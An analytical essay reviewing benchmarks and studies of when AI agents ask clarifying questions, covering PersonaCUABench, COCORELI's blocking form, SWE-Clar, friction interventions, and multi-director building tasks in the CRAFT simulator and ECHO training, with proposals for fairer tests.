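PersonaCUABench has 74 tasks. For each task, a language model plays four users with different backgrounds, who make the request in their own words and may leave out requirements. The agent can ask up to five questions. Information tasks involve finding and comparing things on live websites, and action tasks involve steps such as booking a stay or sending an email.

| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks |
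|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Users left out requirements mainly on information tasks, which is where the agents asked least. The percentages include requests with nothing missing, so they don't show exactly how often an agent asked when it needed to. On action tasks, many of the agents' questions were only requests for confirmation. Agents asked in 78 percent of cases where the user wanted to review something first, and in 16 percent of cases where the user told them to act.

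Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 percent were about something the user had already said. When agents asked about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on action tasks. With the original wording, agents met the same information requirements 61 percent of the time.

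When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the users' requests did not improve. It went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be chance. On action tasks with the original wording, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The simulated user answered some unnecessary questions by inventing constraints, such as a year that didn't match the website's data. Real users might invent constraints less often, but a rule that the agent must always ask a question isn't enough.

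Better questions would also fix only part of the problem. In 60 percent of the cases with lost points, the agent had used what the user said and still got something wrong. In 17 percent, it missed only requirements the user had never mentioned.

### A form that blocks the action

A developer can make it impossible for the agent to act while a required detail is missing. Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025), in *COCORELI*, built such a system for a construction task with one architect and one builder. The builder places screws, nuts and other parts on a grid and cannot correct a wrong placement afterwards. The system works as follows:

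1. It identifies the part that the instruction mentions and opens a form for it, with every entry empty.
2. A language model fills in the details it finds in the instruction, such as color and position, and leaves the others empty.
3. If a required entry is still empty, the system blocks the action and asks about that entry.
4. When the form is complete, the system checks the placement against the physical rules and carries it out.

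In an example from Bhar and colleagues at SIGDIAL 2026, the architect says, "Place a screw to the right of the nut." The form has a part and a location but no color, so the system asks, "What is the color of the screw?"

The researchers compared five systems on pairs of instructions that were missing details. The "separate prompts" system divided the work among several prompts but had no block on acting too early.

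| System | Noticed the gap | Invented a color | Invented a location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 54.5% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 53.5% | 46.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, separate prompts | 98.5% | 44.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with ReAct | 96.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| COCORELI, using Llama 3.1 8B | 96.5% | 0% | 0% |

The Llama 3 70B system noticed nearly every gap but still invented a location most of the time, so noticing a gap is not enough to keep an agent from acting too early. COCORELI, which blocks the agent from acting, invented nothing even though it used a much smaller model. But ReAct invented almost nothing without a block, which weakens the argument that agents need one. A block is most useful when even a rare mistake would be serious.

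The form also doesn't make the agent better at building. When the instructions were complete, COCORELI built 5 of 10 complex shapes correctly and the system with separate prompts built 7, although COCORELI got more of the individual steps right.

Some actions need permission as well as details. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of "give Sarah a bonus", where the agent must find out which Sarah, how much and why. It also treats the lack of clear approval for a consequential step as a separate gap. An agent with several instructors could ask for the details and the approval on one form. For the release announcement, the form would have entries for the text, time, recipients and lawyer's approval.

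### Questions before work

An agent can also finish asking before it starts any work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, then questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses. Once it stops, it has to write the software without contacting the client again.

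The table shows the share of projects that passed every test.

| What the agent could find out | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time, including while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Both models did much better when they had to ask first, even though the other arrangement gave them more chances to ask. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that receive answers while coding may confuse their old assumptions with the current requirements. Agents that can ask later may also put off their questions. That would explain the lower scores, because Gulati and colleagues found that answers lose value as work builds up.

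The test favored asking questions early because the simulated client's requirements never changed. In the real conversations behind the projects, clients revealed on average 69 percent of their additional requirements in the first quarter of the recorded period and the other 31 percent later. An agent that asks first should still let people correct it afterwards.

The agents also stopped asking too soon. Across nine models, they had full details of only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, on average, when they stopped. An agent therefore needs a better way to decide when to act than its own impression that it knows enough.

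With several instructors, that test can be a list of people and topics. Before the builder places anything in the bottom layer, each director could describe the three cells they see. The nine descriptions would cover seven of the nine cells, with the corners (0,0) and (0,2) described twice. The builder could compare the two descriptions of each corner before placing a block there. Repeating this before each layer would give everyone less to remember than describing the whole structure at the start.

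The builder should still expect some wrong answers, since nobody checks human directors' replies before the agent sees them. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the client's replies first. It sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and about half of those had been wrong.

### Work that can be undone

An agent can still do some work while it waits for an answer. Krentsel and colleagues propose that when nobody is available to settle a question, the agent should take only reversible actions. For example, it can work in an isolated copy of the system and return to a saved version if the answer differs from what it assumed. Actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders need explicit approval.

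For changes to live software, they recommend exposing the new version in stages:

1. Test it in a simulation or on recorded requests.
2. Let it process copies of live requests without affecting users.
3. Release it to a small group.
4. Extend it gradually to everyone, with automatic checks and a tested way back.

These are established engineering practices, but the paper argues for using them with agents and doesn't test how well that works.

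The release assistant could follow a similar sequence. While it waits for the lawyer, it can write the announcement and show a draft to the engineer and the marketer. Once the lawyer approves, it can send the announcement to twenty customers and then to the rest. Sending to a small group first limits how many people see a mistake, but it doesn't make the action reversible, because those twenty customers will already have read the announcement.

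People can also mistake a draft for a decision. If the draft reads "available Wednesday" while the date is still undecided, the lawyer may assume that the others have agreed on it. The assistant should mark the date as unconfirmed in the draft itself.

In the puzzle, the builder can likewise keep building elsewhere in the bottom layer while a question about the orange block is unanswered, but shouldn't cover that block.

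The agent also needs to know whether an attempt to undo something has worked. *Designing for Doubt* describes tools that give an unclear response or take time to show a change. If the agent cancels one room and immediately books another, the workshop might end up with two rooms. The agent should check the first booking and, if it can't tell what happened, hand the problem to a person.

### Making a group look again

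Sometimes nobody asks about a point because everyone thinks it is settled. Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained a model to slow a group down at such moments. They define a *frictive state* as one in which people hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task. A *friction intervention* is a remark that prompts them to re-examine their beliefs in light of the evidence, without necessarily taking a side.

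For example, Director 1 and the builder might believe that the orange block is small while Director 2 believes it is large. Before stacking anything on it, the builder could ask, "Who can see the whole length of this block?" The question gives Director 2 a reason to speak without suggesting that Director 1 is wrong.

The researchers started from two collections of group conversations. In one, groups discussed a logic puzzle about cards, and in the other, groups of three worked out the weights of colored blocks. People seldom made such remarks, only about three or four times per group, so GPT-4o wrote many more examples and scored them. Each training example contained a conversation *x*, a description φ of the conflicting beliefs, a better remark f₁ and a worse one f₂. Training compares the new model π with the starting model π₀:

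ΔR = log [π(f₁ | φ, x) / π₀(f₁ | φ, x)] − log [π(f₂ | φ, x) / π₀(f₂ | φ, x)]

ΔR is positive if training has raised the probability of the better remark by a larger factor than that of the worse one. ΔR′ is calculated the same way, but without φ. Training minimizes the average of (1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))², where β is a constant that controls how far the new model moves from the old one. The model thus learns to prefer the better remark both when it has a description of the disagreement and when it has only the conversation, as it does in use.

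GPT-4o then compared the trained model's remarks with the starting model's. On the card puzzle, it chose the trained model's remarks 76 percent of the time. When the model was trained with DPO, a standard method, the figure was 71 percent. The figures were 92 and 83 percent on simulated conversations about the weights, and 91 and 89 percent on the real recordings of that task. The last two are too close to show which method is better.

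These results show only that GPT-4o judged the remarks favorably. GPT-4o had also written the training examples, and no group heard the remarks and responded to them, so the results don't show whether the remarks help people. Nath and colleagues warn that too many interventions could stop a group from making progress. They suggest intervening only when a separate program finds that the task is at risk, or at most once per set number of utterances. For the builder, a good time to intervene would be just before it starts a new layer, because mistakes in the layers below will then be harder to fix.

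### A checklist for one block

COCORELI's form has one entry for each detail, which works when one architect knows everything. With three directors, one of them could fill it before the others speak. For example, "Small, orange, (0,0), bottom layer" fills every entry, so the system would place the wrong block.

The agent therefore needs a second set of entries for the people involved. Before each action, it can check whose view is relevant, who has spoken, who has confirmed the action, and what could be undone. Speaking is different from confirming, since Director 2 may have mentioned "some orange on the left" without agreeing to a small block there.

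The table shows the checklist applied to the orange block, first after Director 1 describes and approves a small one, and then after Director 2 answers a question about the block's length.

| | Plan: small block at (0,0) | Plan: long block across (0,0) and (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view bears on it? | Directors 1 and 2 | Directors 1 and 2 |
| Who has spoken? | Director 1: "small, in the left cell" | Director 1, as before; Director 2: "large, across the left and middle cells" |
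| Who has confirmed? | Director 1 | Director 2 directly; Director 1's earlier answer still applies |
| What could be undone? | The placement, cheaply, until something covers the block | The same |
| Next step | Ask Director 2 | Place the block |

Let V(a) be the instructors whose views bear on action *a*, and C(a) those who have confirmed it. The agent still has to hear from V(a) \ C(a), the instructors in V(a) who haven't confirmed the action. For the small block, V = {1, 2} and C = {1}, so the builder still has to hear from Director 2. It doesn't have to wait for Director 3, who can't see either cell.

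When the plan changes, earlier confirmations may no longer apply. Director 1's approval still applies here only because both blocks look the same from Director 1's side. If Director 2 had said the block was yellow, the builder would have to ask Director 1 again.

A missing confirmation doesn't always justify a question. The builder uses the checklist to identify whose answer could change the move, then compares p × L with *c* to decide whether to ask for that answer before making it.

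Before taking an action that nobody can undo, the agent should normally have confirmation from everyone whose knowledge or approval bears on the action. That may be far fewer people than are in the channel.

### When nobody answers

A strict block can leave the agent stuck. When Bhar and colleagues disabled COCORELI's questions, it completed none of 20 tasks that were missing details. An instructor who never replies also stalls the part of the job that depends on them.

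The agent should first do whatever doesn't depend on the answer. It can then ask someone else who knows the fact or has authority to decide in the absence of the person it first asked. If it still has no answer and the next step is reversible, it can go ahead on an assumption, but it must tell people what it assumed because colleagues may otherwise build on the assumption unknowingly.

How long the agent should wait depends on how likely a reply still is. Suppose acting without the answer has an expected loss of €60, and each hour of delay costs €10. The agent should wait another hour if the chance of a reply in that hour is above 10/60, or about 17 percent. If that chance falls as the silence continues, the agent should stop waiting once it drops below 17 percent. This calculation applies only to actions the agent is allowed to take without the answer. If an action needs the lawyer's approval,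 the agent still needs that approval after a long silence.

A deadline for a reply should come with a safe default. The release assistant can write, "If I haven't heard from you by 17:00, I'll move the announcement to Thursday." It shouldn't write that it will send the announcement unless the lawyer objects, because a lawyer who is ill would then appear to have approved it. Delay can also do harm, so whoever has authority over the release should agree to the default beforehand.

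If the agent can't safely go further, it should hand the decision to a person with authority. Its message should say what is still undecided, whom it has asked, what it has already done and what harm further delay would do. If the message said only "Waiting for approval", that person would have to reconstruct the whole problem.

People can also end up waiting for one another. The lawyer may want to see the final wording before setting limits, while the marketer wants to know the limits before writing. An agent that waits for both will never start. If it records who is waiting for what, it can detect the deadlock and break it with a reversible step, such as writing a rough draft for both to correct.

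None of the directors can see cells (1,1) and (2,1), so no one can confirm what belongs there. If a director had to describe every block before the builder placed it, the builder could never fill these cells. A rule that everyone who can see a cell must agree would allow any block there, because no one's agreement would be needed. The builder needs a separate rule for these cells, such as guessing from the surrounding structure and recording the choice as a guess.

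### When a complete form is wrong

Bhar and colleagues acknowledge that COCORELI doesn't handle complete instructions that it has misread. If the architect says "left" and the system records "right", the form is full, so the system acts. Agents can also fill in missing information themselves. *ClarEval* describes agents that invent a constraint instead of asking a question, such as "I will assume the data is sorted".

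Recording the speaker's name and exact words in each entry gives some protection against both errors. A program can treat an entry without a speaker as empty, and a person can check the entry against the quote and notice if one says "left" and the other says "right". This won't catch an instructor's own mistake, or an accurate statement that covers only part of the block. To catch those, the agent has to restate the planned action to the people whose views bear on it.

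Even the instructors' approval may mean little if they don't look carefully. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered an assistant's questions spent less time checking its recommendations. Director 2 could say the plan is all right without looking at the picture, so the builder should also ask which cells the block fills, which Director 2 has to look at the picture to answer.

Developers can also put too much on the form. In one *AgentAbstain* case, a Claude Opus model had the order number it needed but still asked for the customer's account number, which the task didn't require. The question delayed a harmless action. Developers should make an entry required only if a different value could change what the agent does, or if the agent needs that person's permission.

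## How well do current models do in the builder's place?

In three linked studies from a laboratory at Colorado State University, language models play both the builder and the directors in the CRAFT simulator. Builders generally made far more progress when software showed them a list of correct moves than when they had to judge the directors' messages for themselves. The studies provide less evidence about how well builders ask clarifying questions, because none was designed to measure that.

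### Fifteen models as directors

In CRAFT, which appeared in March 2026, Nath and colleagues varied the directors but used the same builder in every game: GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They tested 15 models as directors, with one model playing all three directors in each game. Every model worked on the same 20 structures. Each game started from an empty board and allowed 20 turns. On each turn, one to three randomly chosen directors spoke before the builder acted.

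On each turn, the builder also saw up to five correct moves, which the software found by comparing the board with the target. It was told to pick the move that a director seemed to be asking for, or to ask for clarification if none clearly matched. The software found at least one correct move on 83 to 92 percent of turns, depending on the directors.

The researchers supplied the list so that a bad result would reflect the directors' messages and not the builder's spatial reasoning. This makes the study a better test of the directors than of how well a builder asks clarifying questions, because a builder could have ignored the directors, picked anything on the list and still moved toward the target.

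In the table, progress is the average of three scores between 0 and 1: the share of the target's blocks that are in exactly the right place, how much the blocks in each cell overlap with the target's, and the share of cells that match completely. The last column is the share of turns on which the builder tried to remove a block minus the share on which the board required it.

| Directors | Progress | Turns with a removal | Excess removals, in points |
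|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.675 | 20% | +2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.631 | 12% | −12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.612 | 21% | −12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 28% | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.586 | 28% | +8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.578 | 12% | −8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.557 | 25% | +5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.476 | 36% | +23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.419 | 15% | −28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.339 | 45% | +37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.333 | 43% | +25 |
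| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.312 | 46% | +39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.285 | 40% | +27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.257 | 47% | +40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.257 | 54% | +47 |

The seven proprietary models (the GPT, Claude and Gemini ones) averaged 0.387, while the eight open-weight models averaged 0.525. Larger models were not reliably better directors either, since Qwen2.5 did best at its smallest size. The standard errors are about 0.03 to 0.06, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little.

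### Better messages, worse building

Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade how accurately each director's private reasoning identified a missing block, and how well its message suited its listeners, for example by adding something new. The proprietary models scored higher on both, but the structures they directed came out worse. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest grades, 0.94 for reasoning and 0.79 for messages, but reached a progress of only 0.31. GPT-4o had lower grades, 0.79 and 0.71, but reached 0.59.

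These two grades were also nearly the same whether or not the builder chose a correct move. A third grade, which measured whether all the messages on a turn together gave the builder enough to find a correct move, differed clearly. On whether they made the type of block clear, the messages scored 0.69 to 0.73 when the builder went on to choose correctly and 0.11 to 0.18 when it didn't. Since each message can be clear while the whole set still leaves the move open, a builder should check whether all the messages together point to a single move.

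The researchers think good communicators got poor results because a director who thinks hard about what only they can see notices more blocks that look wrong from their side. The director then asks for those blocks to be removed, which uses up turns. Across the 15 models, the grade for using one's own view accounted for 33 percent of the differences in progress, and excess removals accounted for 61 percent. Together they accounted for 63 percent, so the grade added only 2 percentage points to what excess removals already explained.

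The link between excess removals and poor progress is convincing but unsurprising, because a builder that removes a block can't place one on that turn. The claim that careful thinking causes the removals is weaker. It is based on a correlation across 15 models, and the same small model that played the builder also assigned the grades, which no human checked.

### The same removal, three turns running

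Directors played by GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite asked for too many removals within the first three turns, before mistakes had built up on the board. Other groups did need removals later, because a wrong block from an early turn was by then under other blocks. Overall, about 95 percent of the correct moves were placements.

In one game directed by Qwen2.5 32B, Director 1 asked the builder to remove a large orange block from the "bottom layer", but the orange block was in the second layer, on top of a blue one. Director 2 independently made the same mistake. The simulator rejected the builder's attempt to take a block from under another, so the board didn't change. The directors repeated their instructions, and the builder tried the same thing for three turns, although the list included a correct placement the whole time.

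One question might have ended this: "The bottom layer has a blue block there, and the orange one is above it. Which do you mean?" Every director can see the board, so any of them could have noticed the mistake. If an instruction fails and a director repeats it unchanged, the agent should report why it failed and ask before trying again.

Confusion about layers was the most common reason for a wrong move with nearly all the directors. In another game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 director asked for a small green block on the "second level". The simulator numbers its layers 0, 1 and 2, and the builder chose layer 1, but the block belonged in layer 2. The builder could have avoided the numbering by asking "On top of which block?"

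### A builder alone and a builder with directors

CRAFT's fixed builder was an old model, so its results provide little evidence of how well newer ones can do the job. In July 2026, VanderHoeven and colleagues tested newer models as the builder and varied how much the participants could see.

In the first setup, a builder worked without directors. It saw all three views of the target, and the software showed it three correct moves on each turn. The second setup included the directors, but everyone saw every view. The third kept each view private, as in the original puzzle. In the table, one model plays every role.

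| Set-up | GPT-4.1 mini: gain | GPT-4.1 mini: final | GPT-5.4 mini: gain | GPT-5.4 mini: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone builder with all views | 62.4 points | 92.2% | 63.5 points | 93.4% |
| Directors, all views open | 10.1 points | 39.9% | 16.1 points | 45.9% |
| Directors, private views | 5.8 points | About 36% | 6.5 points | About 36% |

The final percentages include blocks already on the board before the game began, which made up about 30 percent of the structure on average. The last row's totals add that 30 percent to the gains. A target has about 23 positions to fill, so a gain of six points means a group got one or two more of them right in 20 turns.

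The large drop between the first two rows reflects more than the difficulty of conversation. When the directors came back, the builder also lost its list of correct moves and got a tool for trying out the directors' suggestions instead. The study can't show how much of the drop came from replacing the list with the tool.

Comparing open views with private views is fairer, because the directors are present in both. Making the views private cut the gain by roughly half, though the margins of error are wide. But even with open views, the groups built slowly. Every director could have given perfect instructions, and the builder could have checked each one against the target, so these models had trouble working together even without private information.

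GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer builder, reached 92.7 percent alone and 42.6 percent with directors and open views, which puts it between the other two models.

### Why the starting board matters

Every CRAFT game began with an empty board. VanderHoeven and colleagues used six starts, and the choice of start strongly affected the results. The next table comes from 200 games they ran to collect training data, with GPT-4.1 mini in every role.

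| Already on the board | Average gain in completion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 points |
| The bottom layer | 3.1 points |
| The bottom two layers | −4.9 points |
| Director 1's wall | 4.3 points |
| Director 2's wall | 11.5 points |
| Director 3's wall | 14.0 points |

Groups that began with two correct layers usually took apart correct work and left the structure worse than they found it. Having less left to build could explain a smaller improvement, but not a loss.

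An average gain of six points over mixed starts therefore isn't comparable with a CRAFT score from an empty board. The negative figure also suggests a weakness that matters outside the puzzle, where an agent often joins a job already under way. Before it changes anything, such an agent could ask each instructor which parts they are satisfied with.

### Four kinds of faulty instruction

To explain the failures, VanderHoeven and colleagues turned to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say what is true, relevant, sufficient and clear. The researchers translate this into two conditions. Let U be the facts that an instruction states, D the facts in the director's view of the target, and B the facts that are already true of the board. The first condition is that everything in the instruction is true of the director's view and at least some of it is new:

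U ⊆ D, and U ⊄ B

The second is that the builder can recover everything the director still has to convey:

|U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D \ B)| = 1

Suppose a director has three facts left to convey and states two of them correctly. The ratio is 2/3. If the director also adds a false statement, the ratio falls to 2/4, and the instruction fails the first condition too.

The theory predicts that false or irrelevant instructions will cause failed moves, because no correct action corresponds to them. Incomplete, padded or ambiguous instructions should more often lead to legal but wrong moves, and a more capable builder should be able to recover from some of them. The researchers tested these predictions in games with GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.5 9B and three further-trained versions of Qwen as directors. The last column below adds a question that a builder could ask to address each fault.

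| Fault | What the researchers looked for | What they found | A question that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Wrong color, size or layer | Moves succeeded more often when more of the three details were right | "Does it fill one cell or two?" |
| Irrelevant | Instructions from a director whose wall was already complete | Builders that followed them failed more often | "Does your wall already match your picture?" |
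| Too much or too little | Message length | Long messages from the untrained Qwen hurt GPT-4.1 mini but not GPT-5.4 mini | "Which block should I place first?" |
| Unclear | Two instructions from one director in the same turn | Almost no effect | "Which of the two comes first?" |

The pattern fits the theory, but the effects on any single move were small. The correlation between the number of accurate details and the quality of the builder's move was about 0.06 or 0.07, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Length is also a crude sign of padding. Qwen's longest message had 601 words, while GPT-5.4 mini's stayed under 45. And two instructions in one turn are only mildly unclear, since the builder can follow one of them, so the finding doesn't show that builders can cope with a phrase like "Prioritize VIP traffic", which two teams understand differently.

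None of the four faults covers the orange block. Director 1's description is true, relevant, brief and clear, but it can still lead to the wrong move, because the theory's only test is whether an action fits the speaker's own view.

The second condition is also stricter than a builder needs. Read literally, it penalizes a director who describes one block and leaves the others for later, even though the builder can place only one block per turn.

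The researchers also trained Qwen3.5 9B on messages that builders had acted on. In a sample of ten games, the most effective training method raised the share of accurate details from 57 to 96 percent according to GPT-4.1 mini, or from 54 to 79 percent according to a second grader. As in CRAFT, better messages from each director were not enough to reliably improve the building. Two of the three training methods often made it worse.

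### Trying out moves first

The builder did benefit from the tool that let it test suggestions before acting. The tool converts each director's instruction into a move and estimates how much closer that move would bring the structure to the target. The builder then carries out the best move.

VanderHoeven and colleagues combined the tool with three sets of instructions for the builder. The first was the simulator's usual prompt. The second, "literal", told the builder to take messages at face value. The third, "pragmatic", told it to consider which message was most informative and whether anything was false, irrelevant or unclear. The figures are gains in completion when views were private and the same model played every role.

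| Builder's instructions | GPT-4.1 mini, without → with the tool | GPT-5.4 mini, without → with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.4 → 5.8 points | 3.6 → 6.5 points |
| Literal | 2.3 → 6.4 points | 3.9 → 7.8 points |
| Pragmatic | −0.1 → 8.7 points | 2.5 → 8.3 points |

The tool helped in all six cases. Telling the builder to think critically about the messages didn't help by itself, since a builder that suspects a message is wrong still needs a way to check. Both models gained least when they had that prompt and no tool.

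An agent working for real people won't have this tool, because estimating progress toward the target requires access to it, and the agent can't see the target. It can get similar information from its instructors by describing a move before making it and asking, for example, "If I put a small orange block here, will it match your picture?" But each question uses up a turn, while the study's builder could use the tool and still move in the same turn.

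### Training a builder turn by turn

The builders so far were models used as their developers released them. In ECHO, Nath and colleagues trained a model to act as the builder. Their method, which they also used for the number-guessing game with five clue holders, gives the model credit for each turn separately.

The usual alternative is to score the whole game and give every turn the same credit. If a builder makes one excellent decision and several poor ones in a game that ends well, it learns to repeat them all. Two games can also end with the same total for different reasons, and the total can't show which turn deserved the credit.

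The researchers prove that ignoring what it has learned can make an agent much less likely to succeed. They construct a task in which each answer tells the agent what it must do next. An agent that uses the answers always succeeds, while one that ignores them succeeds over *d* turns with a probability of at most 2^(1−d), which is 1 in 16 for five turns.

For the building task, Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 500 structures, with GPT-4.1 mini as the directors. The builder again had a list of correct moves, and it received a reward for each turn.

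| What the builder does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Makes a correct move from the list | The change in progress |
| Asks a clarifying question | −0.05 |
| Makes a legal move that isn't on the list | −0.10 |
| Writes a command that the simulator can't read | −0.10 |
| Tries an impossible move | −0.15 |
| Completes the structure on turn *t* | An extra 0.3 + 0.1 × (20 − t) |

The model plays each structure three times. ECHO then compares the rewards at the same turn across the three games:

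credit = (reward − average reward at that turn) / (standard deviation at that turn + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that on turn 4 the builder places a correct block in one game (0.03), asks a question in another (−0.05) and tries an impossible move in a third (−0.15). The credits are about 1, 0 and −1. Training makes the correct placement more likely and the impossible move less likely, and barely changes how likely the question is.

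### How the trained builder compared with Claude

Nath and colleagues tested the trained builder on 20 new structures, three times each. It completed more of them within 20 turns than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 31.7 percent. Its final progress was close to theirs, and it attempted impossible moves less often than any other model in the test. Of the two Claude models, Sonnet 5 attempted them less often, at a rate of 4.5 percent.

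The Claude models chose from the list on 84 and 86 percent of their moves, compared with 72 percent for the trained builder. The trained builder's games were still slightly shorter, averaging 16.2 turns, compared with 16.4 for Sonnet 4.6 and 16.9 for Sonnet 5. A version of Qwen that learned from the same rewards but got one score for the whole game did worse.

This is a strong result for a model with 7 billion parameters, which had completed only 1.7 percent of the structures before training. But the trained builder had practiced this puzzle for about 2,100 games, and the Claude models had not. Each model played 60 test games, so one completed structure adds 1.7 percentage points, and a modest lead in completion is a difference of only a few games. The building results also come from a single training run.

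The list of correct moves probably explains much of all these builders' success. With the list, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B gained 17 points of progress. In VanderHoeven and colleagues' games with private views, GPT-4.1 mini had the try-out tool but no list, and it gained about 5 points on the same measure even with its best prompt. Both tests used 20 structures and a mixture of starting boards, with GPT-4.1 mini playing the directors. Qwen2.5 7B is probably not the better builder, so the list must have made the task far easier.

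### How the tests score a question

All three studies let the builder ask questions, but they value a question less than a good move. VanderHoeven and colleagues score each turn from 0 to 6. A failed move gets 0, a clarifying question gets 1, and any legal move gets at least 2. A legal move earns further points if it is right for the target, if it matches the view of the director it came from, if every block on the board is now correct, and if the directors agree on it.

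In the orange block example, a careless builder places the wrong small block. Not counting the point for agreement, it gets 2 points because the move is legal and 1 because it matches Director 1's picture. On the next turn, it correctly places a block somewhere else and gets 4. A careful builder asks Director 2 first and gets 1 point, then places the long block and gets 5. After two turns, the careless builder leads by 7 points to 6, but someone will have to undo its mistake.

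The score was originally meant to measure how useful the directors' instructions were, and it makes sense for that purpose because an instruction the builder had to query was less useful than one it could follow. But it ranks the builder's responses in the wrong order when used to measure the builder's judgment.

The same study counts every request for clarification as a failed move in its failure rates, so some of the failures that followed irrelevant instructions may have been good questions. For example, if a director whose wall is finished demands another block and the builder sensibly asks why, the study records a failure, just as if the builder had tried something impossible.

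In CRAFT, Nath and colleagues similarly count a turn as a communication failure whenever the list held a correct move and the builder didn't choose one. These failures include turns where the builder followed its instructions and asked a question because nothing on the list matched the messages. The study blames the directors for them.

ECHO's rewards also shape what a builder learns. In the number game, a question earns more if it rules out more numbers, but in the building task every question lowers the reward by 0.05, whether or not the answer is useful. If the answer helps the builder place the right block on the next turn, ECHO rewards that turn rather than the question, so the builder doesn't learn from the task's rewards that one question was better than another.

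The size of the penalty also discourages asking. Placing a correct small block raises progress by roughly 0.03, since it fills one position in about 23 and usually affects only two of the three scores. If a move is wrong with probability *p* and a wrong one costs 0.10, the builder should ask only when:

0.03 × (1 − p) − 0.10 × p < −0.05

That requires *p* to be above about 62 percent. With only two possibilities, the likelier one has at most a 50 percent chance of being wrong, so under these rewards the builder should never ask whether the orange block is short or long. Nath and colleagues warn that their trained models might ask people too many questions, but in the building task, the rewards seem more likely to produce a builder that asks too few.

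The published building measures don't show which happened. They cover progress, completion, impossible moves, unreadable commands and game length, but not how often the builder asked or what it learned.

### What a fair test would record

None of the three sets of results isolates whether the builder asked the director who could answer its question. In CRAFT, an average of two of the three directors speak on each turn, so each director is silent about a third of the time. A builder could ask Director 2 the right question and hear only from Director 1. A fair test would let the director who was asked reply.

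It would also withhold the list of correct moves and any tool that draws on the target. The simulator knows what each director can see, so it could record the following on every turn without human graders:

- the moves that still fit everything the directors have said
- the directors, if any, whose answer could change the builder's choice among those moves
- the person the builder asked, and whether that person was one of them
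- whether the answer changed the builder's next move
- the turns and the directors' time that the question took

Researchers could use these records to count how often a builder acted when it should have asked, and how often it asked when no answer could have mattered. They could also compare its choice of which director to ask with chance. For the orange block, a builder that chose at random would ask Director 2 one time in three.

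The simulator could also measure the value of a question directly. It could save the game when the builder asks, then continue from that point many times with the question answered and many times with it blocked. The question's value is the average difference in final progress, minus the penalty for asking.

Such a test should include some games in which the directors make mistakes or change their minds, and some with human directors. Model directors always reply when the simulator calls on them, and they receive an exact text description of their view and the board. People misread their pictures, nod instead of speaking, and lose patience. They may also compensate for a bad question, as some people seemed to do in PeopleJoin.

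These studies also need newer models as builders. The newest they include are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and developers have since released considerably stronger models, which may build much better from the same messages. A higher completion score alone wouldn't show that the newer models ask better questions, because a strong builder can also succeed by working out more for itself or repairing its mistakes quickly.
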